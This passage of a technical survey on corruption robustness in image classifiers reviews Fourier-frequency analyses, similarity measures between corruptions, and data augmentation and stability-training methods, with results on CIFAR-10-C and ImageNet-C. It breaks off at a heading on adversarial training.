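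The way the noise was added suggests a reason, though Geirhos and colleagues did not test it. Before adding either kind of noise, they turned the images grey and reduced the contrast to 30%, which put all pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise sets pixels to 0 or 1, far outside that range, so a network can learn to ignore those pixels and rely on the rest, which are undamaged. This strategy fails on uniform noise, which changes every pixel, often by a moderate amount. The two kinds of noise may therefore require different solutions from a network, even though they look alike to people.

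### Image frequencies and the Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues proposed a more general account of which corruptions a training method will help with. A Fourier transform computes the strength and position of each wave that makes up an image. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast also mainly affect low frequencies, while blur mainly removes high ones. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, is equally strong at all frequencies, so it does the most damage at high frequencies, where images are weaker.

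To find out which frequencies upset a network, the team computed a Fourier heat map:

1. Choose a single wave $U_{i,j}$, where $i$ and $j$ give its frequency in the two directions.
2. Add it to each test image $X$ with a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r$, separately in each colour channel: $\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
3. Measure the network's error rate on these images and use it to colour the point $(i,j)$ on the map.
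4. Repeat for the other waves, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

On CIFAR-10, the map of an ordinary network showed high error almost everywhere except at the very centre. Training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones. ImageNet networks showed a similar pattern.

A standard result from signal processing shows why noise training would have this effect. Suppose that at some frequency the image has power $S$ and the noise has power $N$. The linear filter that best recovers the image, called the Wiener filter, multiplies that frequency by

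$$\frac{S}{S+N}$$

If the noise has power 1 at every frequency, the best linear denoising filter keeps 99% of the signal at a low frequency where the image has power 99, but only 20% at a high frequency where the image has power 0.25. A network is not a linear filter, but fine detail in noisy training images is similarly unreliable for it. The network can lower its loss by giving that detail less weight and relying more on broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to any corruption that changes those patterns.

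### The trade-off on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had trained on Gaussian noise. They also trained a third network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from every image before the network processes it. If noise training works by making a network ignore high frequencies, the filter should have similar effects. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities:

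| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% |
| Frosted glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% |

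Noise training and the filter both improved accuracy on noise and reduced it on fog and contrast, as the account predicts. Adversarial training, in which the training images contain changes designed to cause errors, produces a similar trade-off. The account fits the blur results less well. Removing high frequencies directly improved accuracy on defocus and motion blur, but noise training slightly lowered it, so noise training does not simply turn a network into a low-pass filter. Dodge and Karam's noise specialist had also gained almost nothing on blur.

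Noise training raised average accuracy by about 6 points, but the mean corruption error (mCE), with the ordinary network as the baseline, fell only from 100 to 98. This is because the error on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, and mCE weights an increase heavily when the baseline error is small. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this failure on fog.

### Low-frequency noise does not prepare a network for fog

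If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues measured how much fog typically changes each wave in an image, then generated random noise with the same strength at each frequency. Training on this "fog noise" did make the network less sensitive to single low-frequency waves in the heat map. Yet it made accuracy on actual fog worse at every severity:

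| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Fog noise training | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

Their explanation is that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies. The frequency description is also incomplete. It records how strong each wave is but not where the waves line up, so two changes with identical wave strengths can look quite different.

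Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, showed that networks can become more robust to low-frequency corruptions. They took a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on images with altered contrast. It improved on fog, frost and brightness, and its average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 39.1%, while its clean error stayed at 11.8%. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur instead reduced the average error to 32.5% but raised clean error to 13.2%. Both averages include corruptions similar or identical to those used in fine-tuning, so the gains on fog and frost are better evidence of transfer. They suggest that training on real contrast changes makes a network more robust to fog in a way that training on random noise at the same frequencies does not.

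### Two experiments that seem to conflict

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out, much as Geirhos and colleagues had done. They covered 13 of the 15 corruptions in their test, and the results look far more hopeful. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% with ordinary training to 90%, and on frosted glass blur from 57% to 85%. Accuracy on contrast changes rose from 82% to 90%, while accuracy on fog hardly changed, from 90% to 91%.

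Impulse noise is close to a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, and both teams' networks had trained on at least one other kind of noise. The contrast between 90% and 11–14% therefore needs an explanation. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Larger ImageNet photographs, 16 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Noise left out | Uniform or salt-and-pepper | Impulse |
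| Noise in the training set | Salt-and-pepper or uniform | Shot and speckle |
| Strength in training | All strengths mixed, up to 95% of pixels replaced | One severity at a time, the same as in the test |
| Ordinary network on the noise left out | Near 6% | 54% |
| Network trained on the other distortions | 11–14% | 90% |

The two tests differed in how well an ordinary network handled the noise. Yin's ordinary network already classified more than half of the images with impulse noise correctly, so training on other corruptions only had to strengthen cues that it was using with some success. In the other study, an ordinary network recognised almost nothing under the noise.

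Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, also point to severity, and a rough calculation supports them. Uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt3$, and dividing by 0.3 allows for the reduced contrast of the images:

$$\sigma_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{w}{0.3\sqrt{3}}$$

The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. Geirhos and colleagues used values of $w$ up to 0.9, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.7 before pixel values are clipped to the range between black and white. That is more than four times the ImageNet-C maximum, and three of their eight noise levels exceed anything in ImageNet-C.

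Training on strong noise can improve accuracy on other kinds of corruption. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of each batch and found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. Accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Yin and colleagues had added noise of varying strength to every training image. This brought almost no gain on the nine corruptions other than noise that they tested on ImageNet, where their published figures average 53.5% with ordinary training and 53.7% with noise training.

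Rusak and colleagues left half the images clean, started from a trained network and tuned the noise level, any of which could help explain their better result. They also used the ImageNet-C files, which are slightly JPEG-compressed and which Yin and colleagues avoided. Noise training improves accuracy on compressed images, so the compression may account for part of the improvement. The gain is an average over many corruptions, and noise training can still lower accuracy on some of them.

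### Measuring similarity between corruptions

The experiments so far suggest that training helps with a new corruption when it resembles one in the training set, but "resembles" is vague. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, gave it a numerical definition. They began with a network that had only ordinary training and took the values $\hat f(x)$ in its last inner layer. For any image operation $t$, they averaged how much it changes these values over a sample of images:

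$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two operations are similar if they change the values in similar ways, even if they alter different pixels.

A training scheme usually applies many random operations, so the team also had to decide how to compare a whole collection with one corruption. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. These networks needed far fewer corrupted images than the invented texture-and-shape classifier, apparently because they learned to handle rare noisy images without changing how they treated the rest. What matters is therefore how close the nearest training operation comes to the corruption, which Mintun and colleagues call the minimal sample distance:

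$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here $A$ is a large sample of training operations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption.

To test the measure, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. Error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

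A training set that excludes the test corruptions can still include operations that visibly resemble them. Overlaying sideways-shifted copies of an image produces an effect like motion blur, and training on such images improved accuracy on motion blur even though no training operation was a blur. Solarising an image, which inverts its bright pixels, helped with impulse noise because both put stray bright pixels into the picture.

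### How similarity and severity fit together

The definition of similarity also helps to explain why severity matters. Because $f(t)$ measures a change from the clean image, two operations can never be further apart than the sum of their separate effects:

$$\lVert f(a)-f(c)\rVert\le\lVert f(a)\rVert+\lVert f(c)\rVert$$

Mild corruptions of any kind leave an image close to its clean version, so their effects must be fairly similar. Training on mild shot noise can therefore help with mild impulse noise, and vice versa. This may not hold for strong corruptions, because they can differ much more. Strong impulse noise turns most pixels black or white, while strong shot noise adds heavy noise to every pixel, and their effects on the network may have little in common.

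This is the most plausible way to reconcile the two experiments, but nobody has tested it directly, either by repeating one experiment at the other's severities or by measuring the distance between the two kinds of noise in Geirhos's images. The smaller images and matched severities in Yin's experiment may also have helped. The distance measure is also imperfect. Mintun and colleagues found one new kind of noise that it placed far from the standard corruptions, yet every training method they tested on ImageNet handled that noise better than ordinary training did.

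They then checked whether gains on the standard benchmark would survive a change of corruptions. From 30 new corruptions they selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, without looking at how any special training method performed, and adjusted the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
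|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix kept much of its advantage on the new corruptions. These corruptions were not simply harder, because five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design, showed no consistent increase in error. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many operations unlike the test corruption to a training scheme does little harm as long as the scheme includes a similar one. They therefore expect broad mixtures of operations to protect against more unforeseen corruptions than any single kind of noise or blur.

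## Data augmentation methods up to AugMix

Before AugMix, few augmentation methods were designed to combine such a broad mix of operations. Most were designed to raise accuracy on clean test images, and any protection against corruptions was a by-product.

Each method replaces a training example $(x,y)$ with an altered one $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$. The label $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The methods differ in how they alter the image and whether they also alter the label.

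### Cutout

Cutout covers a randomly placed square of each training image with a uniform colour and leaves the label alone. With $M$ for a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

$$\tilde x=(1-M)\odot x \qquad\qquad \tilde y=y$$

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted networks to cope with partly hidden objects and to use the whole picture instead of a few striking details. Their first version covered the area the network had responded to most strongly, often a head, a leg or a wheel. Covering a randomly placed square worked just as well. The square can extend past the edge of the picture, so some training images lose very little, which they found critical for good results.

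Cutout worked best with a square 16 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. DeVries and Taylor suggest that the best square is smaller on CIFAR-100 because finer distinctions depend more on small details and less on context. Cutout lowered a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 from 4.7% to 4.0%.

A network that can recognise a cat without its face has presumably learned more than one cue, which might help when a corruption destroys one of them. But Cutout leaves every pixel outside the masked square clean, so fine detail there remains a reliable guide to the label. Noise and blur damage fine detail across the whole image. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that Cutout encourages networks to use high-frequency detail.

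### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two randomly chosen training images, and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The blending weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. When $\alpha$ is 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, one of the two images usually dominates.

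Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) hoped *mixup* would stop networks from memorising their training examples and make them less sensitive to adversarial changes. In one test, they gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. The final error on correctly labelled test images was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup. On ImageNet, mixup lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.6% to 22.1%, but only with long training.

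The argument for mixup's robustness is that blended labels teach the network to change its predictions linearly between training examples. If it did so exactly, moving an image a distance $d$ towards another image at distance $D$ would change the class probabilities by only $d/D$. But this applies only to directions that lead to other training images, and random noise rarely points that way. Mixup might also help more directly, because objects in a blended image are fainter and overlaid with irrelevant shapes, somewhat like objects in fog.

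CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the picture,

$$\tilde x=(1-M)\odot x_i+M\odot x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y=(1-a)\,y_i+a\,y_j$$

Like Cutout, CutMix hides part of the object, but it fills the gap with a patch from another training image, which the network can also learn from. *CutMix* (2019) reports a gain of 2.28 percentage points in ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, and better robustness. There is little reason to expect these improvements to extend to noise or blur, since every pixel of a CutMix image comes from a clean photograph. The method may even reward a network for identifying an object from a small piece of it.

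### AutoAugment

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses a search program to choose a policy, which is a set of several sub-policies. Each sub-policy has two operations, such as a rotation and a shear, each with its own probability and strength. For each image, the training program picks one sub-policy at random and leaves the label unchanged.

A small controller network proposes policies, and its reward for each one is the accuracy on clean validation images of a classifier trained with that policy. This search requires training thousands of classifiers, according to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), which proposes a search that needs less computation. The final policy combines the five best policies into a list of 25 sub-policies. Cubuk and colleagues used it to reach 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

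The search did not take corruptions into account, but a longer list of operations is more likely to include one that resembles a given corruption. Two of the operations, contrast and brightness changes, are also test corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a fair test must exclude them.

### Patch Gaussian

Adding Gaussian noise to whole images makes networks more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images, whereas Cutout improves clean accuracy without improving robustness to noise. Lopes and colleagues combined the two by adding noise only inside a square:

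$$\tilde x=\text{clip}\,(x+M\odot\varepsilon),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2) \qquad\qquad \tilde y=y$$

Clipping keeps the pixel values between black and white. The value of $\sigma$ varies at random from image to image. When the square covers the whole image, the method is the same as ordinary training with noise. Very strong noise in a small square erases the content there, much as Cutout does.

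Patch Gaussian often leaves part of the image clean, so the network can still use fine detail but cannot rely on it everywhere. Fourier heat maps support this explanation. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian still responded to high-frequency waves in their first layer, but those waves caused fewer errors.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 96.6% clean accuracy with Patch Gaussian, 96.2% with ordinary training and 94.1% with noise over the whole image. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, but also lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

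Patch Gaussian breaks the benchmark's training rule because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. To see how much this matters, Lopes and colleagues also tested on 12 corruptions without the extra JPEG compression, using their ordinary ResNet-50 as the baseline. The mCE was 0.872 over all 12 corruptions but 0.969 over the nine that are not noise. By these figures, about four-fifths of the improvement came from the three kinds of noise. Mintun and colleagues likewise found that Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

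Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, retested Patch Gaussian with five runs of each network. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 73.0% to 81.4% and on clean images from 93.9% to 94.3%. Adding noise to the whole image raised accuracy on corrupted images slightly more, to 83.3%, but lowered clean accuracy to 91.7%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Patch Gaussian improved accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point, and repeated runs of the same network varied by nearly that much.

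### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting, chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The label is still that of the photograph. An already trained network turns the photograph and the painting into inner-layer values $c$ and $s$. For each filter, the program then gives the photograph's values the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's values:

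$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture. The means and standard deviations carry much of the colour and brushwork, while the layout of the values carries the shapes. The aim was to make texture useless as a cue, so that the classifier would learn to respond more strongly to shape.

Training on the stylized pictures alone did not lower mCE, but adding the original photographs to the training set did:

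| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Photographs and stylized pictures | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on photographs | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The mixture helped on all 15 corruptions except brightness and zoom blur. Fine-tuning on photographs restored clean accuracy but undid more than half of the improvement in mCE. The cue explanation predicts this loss, because texture again reliably indicates the label during fine-tuning.

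### The methods compared on CIFAR-10-C

These papers used different networks and tests, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same four convolutional architectures with each method and averaged the results. Their version of AutoAugment leaves out the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

| Training | Clean error | CIFAR-10-C error |
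|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |

Cutout and CutMix lowered clean error but not corruption error. Cutout had the lowest clean error of the methods compared, so choosing a method by clean error would have brought no gain on corrupted images. CutMix had higher corruption error than standard training on all four networks, so the robustness reported in the CutMix paper does not extend to these corruptions. Cutout's effect ranged from 2.1 points worse to 0.1 points better, which is good evidence that it does not help much but only weak evidence that it does harm. The Fourier heat map of a network trained with Cutout showed a weakness to high frequencies similar to that of a network with standard training.

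Mixup was better than standard training on every network, by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Networks trained with it still misclassified nearly a quarter of the corrupted images.

### The methods compared on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with methods designed for large images. They replaced Patch Gaussian with Patch Uniform, a version that uses uniform noise, and tried 30 settings. The last three columns give the corruption error for one type of noise, one weather effect and one digital effect.

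| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Fog | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 | 79 | 75 | 77 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 | 67 | 75 | 71 |
| Stylized-ImageNet with photographs | 27.2% | 73.3 | 69 | 69 | 64 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 | 69 | 64 | 57 |

The three methods have similar averages but help with different corruptions. Adding noise in patches did not help with fog, while AutoAugment helped with fog and pixelation and was the only one of the three to lower error on clean images. The AutoAugment model also trained for 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number, which may account for some of its lead.

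Scores from different papers need more care, because even ordinary ResNet-50s differ by more than 5 points in mCE. The improvement over each paper's own baseline is much more consistent than the scores:

| Method | Source | Ordinary training | With the method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet with photographs | Geirhos and colleagues | 76.7 | 69.3 | 7.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet with photographs | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80.6 | 73.3 | 7.3 |
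| AutoAugment | Lopes and colleagues | 75.3 | 67.4 | 7.9 |
| AutoAugment | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80.6 | 72.7 | 7.9 |

AugMix scores 68.4, compared with 80.6 for standard training (lower is better). In the one paper that tested both AugMix and AutoAugment, AugMix is ahead by 4.3 points. Lopes and colleagues report 67.4 for AutoAugment in a separate paper, so comparing scores across the two papers would misleadingly favor AutoAugment.

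### Two very different results for AutoAugment

The reported gains from AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C also differ between papers. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy from 77% to 86%, a gain of almost 9 points and the best result among the methods they compared. In the AugMix paper, the gain averaged 3 points. Three differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

Yin's team tested speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, but this explains very little of the difference between the two teams' results. On the 13 corruptions that both teams used, Yin's published figures average 78.2% with ordinary training and 86.3% with AutoAugment, which is still a gain of about 8 points.

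Yin and colleagues removed only brightness and contrast from AutoAugment, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also removed colour, sharpness and Cutout. The sharpness operation can also soften an image, so it may have prepared Yin's network for blur. Some evidence against this explanation comes from *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022), where restoring brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness to AugMix left its error on CIFAR-10-C unchanged at 10.9%. But AugMix combines its operations at random and may have enough variety without these four. AutoAugment uses a fixed list of operations that were tuned together, so removing five of them could harm it more.

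Yin used a wide residual network with 28 layers. The closest match in the AugMix paper has 40 layers but is only a fifth as wide, and it gained 3.0 points. Larger networks may benefit more from augmentation. Lopes and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian lowered mCE by 3.9 points for ResNet-50 and by 7.1 for the much deeper ResNet-200.

The last two differences probably explain most of the disagreement, but nobody has varied one while holding the other fixed. AutoAugment does help on CIFAR-10-C, but the size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

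### How AugMix works

AugMix uses AutoAugment's operations without the search. Five of its nine operations rotate, shear or shift the picture, and the other four change its tones, for example by solarising it. For each training image $x$, the program does the following:

1. It makes three copies and applies to each a random chain of one to three operations, at random strengths.
2. It averages the three results with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
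3. It blends this average with the original image, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Chaining many operations produces varied images but soon makes them unrecognisable. AugMix averages the outputs of several short chains with the original image, which gives variety while keeping the object visible, so the original label still applies.

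The program makes two such images, $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$, from each original. If $p$, $\tilde p_1$ and $\tilde p_2$ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the three images, the loss is

$$\ell(p,y)+\gamma\,\text{JS}(p;\tilde p_1;\tilde p_2)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute the divergence, the program takes the average $\bar p$ of the three sets of probabilities and measures how far each set departs from it:

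$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,\bar p]+\text{KL}[\tilde p_1\,\|\,\bar p]+\text{KL}[\tilde p_2\,\|\,\bar p]\big),\qquad \text{KL}[p\,\|\,\bar p]=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\bar p_k}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and the first altered image but 0.6 on the second. The average is 0.8, and the divergence is about 0.06, whereas it would be zero if the three probabilities were equal. This consistency term does not use the label, so it penalises disagreement between the three predictions whether or not they are correct.

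### AugMix's results and the contribution of each part

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix had an average error of 12.5% over the four networks, less than half the 29.0% of standard training. Its clean error was 5.1%, about the same as the other methods'. On ImageNet-C, its mCE of 68.4 and clean error of 22.4% were both the lowest in the comparison. The gain was smaller than on CIFAR-10-C, since the fall in mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 corresponds to a fall in plain error rate from roughly 64% to 54%.

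AugMix improved on standard training for all 15 corruptions. The largest gains were on contrast, where corruption error fell from 79 to 58, and on motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66. The gain on motion blur probably comes from overlaying shifted copies of the same image. AutoAugment was better than AugMix on fog, brightness and pixelation. Adding stylized pictures to AugMix lowered mCE further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

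To find out which parts of the method matter, Hendrycks and colleagues added them step by step to the narrow wide residual network:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| AugMix (all three) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

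On CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone account for 9.9 points of AugMix's 15.7-point reduction in error. Mixing accounts for another 3.9 points, and the consistency loss for the last 1.9. More mixing does not always help, since combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

Choosing operations at random also did much better on CIFAR-10-C than AutoAugment's searched policy, which had an error of 23.9% with the same network and the same restrictions on operations. Variety therefore seems to matter more than tuning, at least on that benchmark. On ImageNet-C, random operations alone had an mCE of 76.1, worse than AutoAugment's 72.7, so AugMix's lead on large images must depend more on mixing and the consistency loss.

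Soklaski and colleagues later added single waves, like those in a Fourier heat map, to AugMix's list of operations, which lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.9%. On the strongest CIFAR-100-C corruptions, the change improved results for several types of noise and digital damage but worsened them for contrast and impulse noise.

### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Augmentation is still a dominant approach in 2026 and has moved further towards random choice. TrivialAugment, for instance, applies one randomly chosen operation at a random strength to each image and needs no search or tuning. The best image classifiers distributed with the software library PyTorch combine it with Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing, which is very similar to Cutout.

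Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, compared many of these methods on one wide residual network. Besides CIFAR-10-C, they used the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had designed. The figures are accuracies, each from the best of three runs:

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
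| Standard | 94.6% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Random Erasing | 95.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 96.6% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| AugMix | 95.8% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 96.8% | 91.7% | 86.1% |

AugMix's advantage over standard training held up six years later on a different network. Cutout and CutMix deserve a somewhat better reputation than they have, because the benefit of hiding part of an image depends on which corruptions are in the test. Random Erasing, which also hides part of an image, gained only about 1 point on CIFAR-10-C but 8 on the dissimilar corruptions, perhaps because some of those cover parts of the picture.

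The paper's own method adds a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. About half of the images in each training pass are synthetic, and style transfer redraws some images of both kinds to look like paintings. This made the synthetic images less like real photographs by the usual statistical measure, but training on them worked better. Siedel and colleagues think the reason is that generated images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, which style transfer replaces.

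This method reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C in December 2025, when combined with TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise and trained for 600 passes through the data. The previous leader on the public leaderboard RobustBench, NoisyMix, which adds noise and a form of Mixup to AugMix, reached 92.8% with equally long training. The comparison with AugMix is less strict, because TrivialAugment includes the brightness and contrast changes that AugMix excludes.

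Most of the progress on CIFAR-10-C came from combining simple operations. With normal-length training, the synthetic and stylized images added only 0.7 points to the best combination in the table. They mattered more on TinyImageNet, where accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.3% with that combination to 49.3% with synthetic images, style transfer and TrivialAugment. Adding Mixup and CutMix to the new method lowered accuracy, and AugMix's consistency loss gave no significant gain.

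The 600-pass network classified 97.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its accuracy fell by only about 3.5 points on the standard corruptions. On the dissimilar corruptions it fell by 8.6 points, to 88.4%. On TinyImageNet, the method's accuracy after equally long training still fell from 74.7% on clean images to about 50% on corrupted ones.

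## Training for stable predictions and adversarial robustness

Several methods, including AugMix with its consistency loss, change the training objective as well as the images. They aim to keep the network's output nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Stability training uses random changes, while adversarial training searches for the most harmful change within a limit.

### Stability training

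*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) addresses cases in which a network gives different answers for nearly identical images. In one video, a network's score for "fox" was 27% in one frame and 63% in the next, though the two frames look the same.

Training on noisy copies with the usual label seems an obvious remedy. But on an image-ranking task, training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 lowered the network's score from 7,312 to 6,300, and noise of 0.2 lowered it to 5,065. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which means that the network no longer learned its original task well. They therefore left the noisy copies out of the ordinary loss and used them only in a second term:

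$$\ell(p(x),y)+\gamma\,D(x,x'),\qquad D(x,x')=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the image $x$ with Gaussian noise added, $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the noisy one. Then $D$ is 0.55. If the probability were 0.9 on both images, $D$ would fall to 0.33 but not to zero, because it also includes the uncertainty of the clean prediction. The term therefore favours confident predictions as well as stable ones.

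To save computation, the team first trained the network normally and then fine-tuned only its last layers with the new objective. On ImageNet, this improved accuracy on compressed images without lowering it on the originals:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

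The training used noise and not compression, so the network had become more robust to a change outside its training data.

### Mixed results on other distortions

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with ordinary data augmentation, using a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes. When they augmented the training data with shrunken and re-enlarged images, even the best resulting network did nearly 10% worse on JPEG-compressed images than the network they started from. Stability training on the same images neither helped nor harmed. It worked best with Gaussian noise, which also improved results on resized and compressed images. But training on noise did not noticeably improve results on rotated or cropped images.

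The team reported the best and worst results from many settings rather than picking one setting in advance. Results from stability training varied much less between settings, which matters to a developer who cannot test on the distortion that will occur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with stability training for five passes through the data, and every setting they tried raised its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. The method did not help even on noise, though it made predictions slightly more stable on ImageNet-P.

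Their settings were mild. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists uniform noise of at most 0.1 and values of $\gamma$ up to 0.1. Such noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Zheng and colleagues had searched noise levels up to 0.4 and weights up to 1. The failure is therefore good evidence against mild stability training but provides little evidence about stronger versions. The 2016 success on ImageNet is also limited evidence, because it covers only one of the 15 corruptions.

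### Adversarial training

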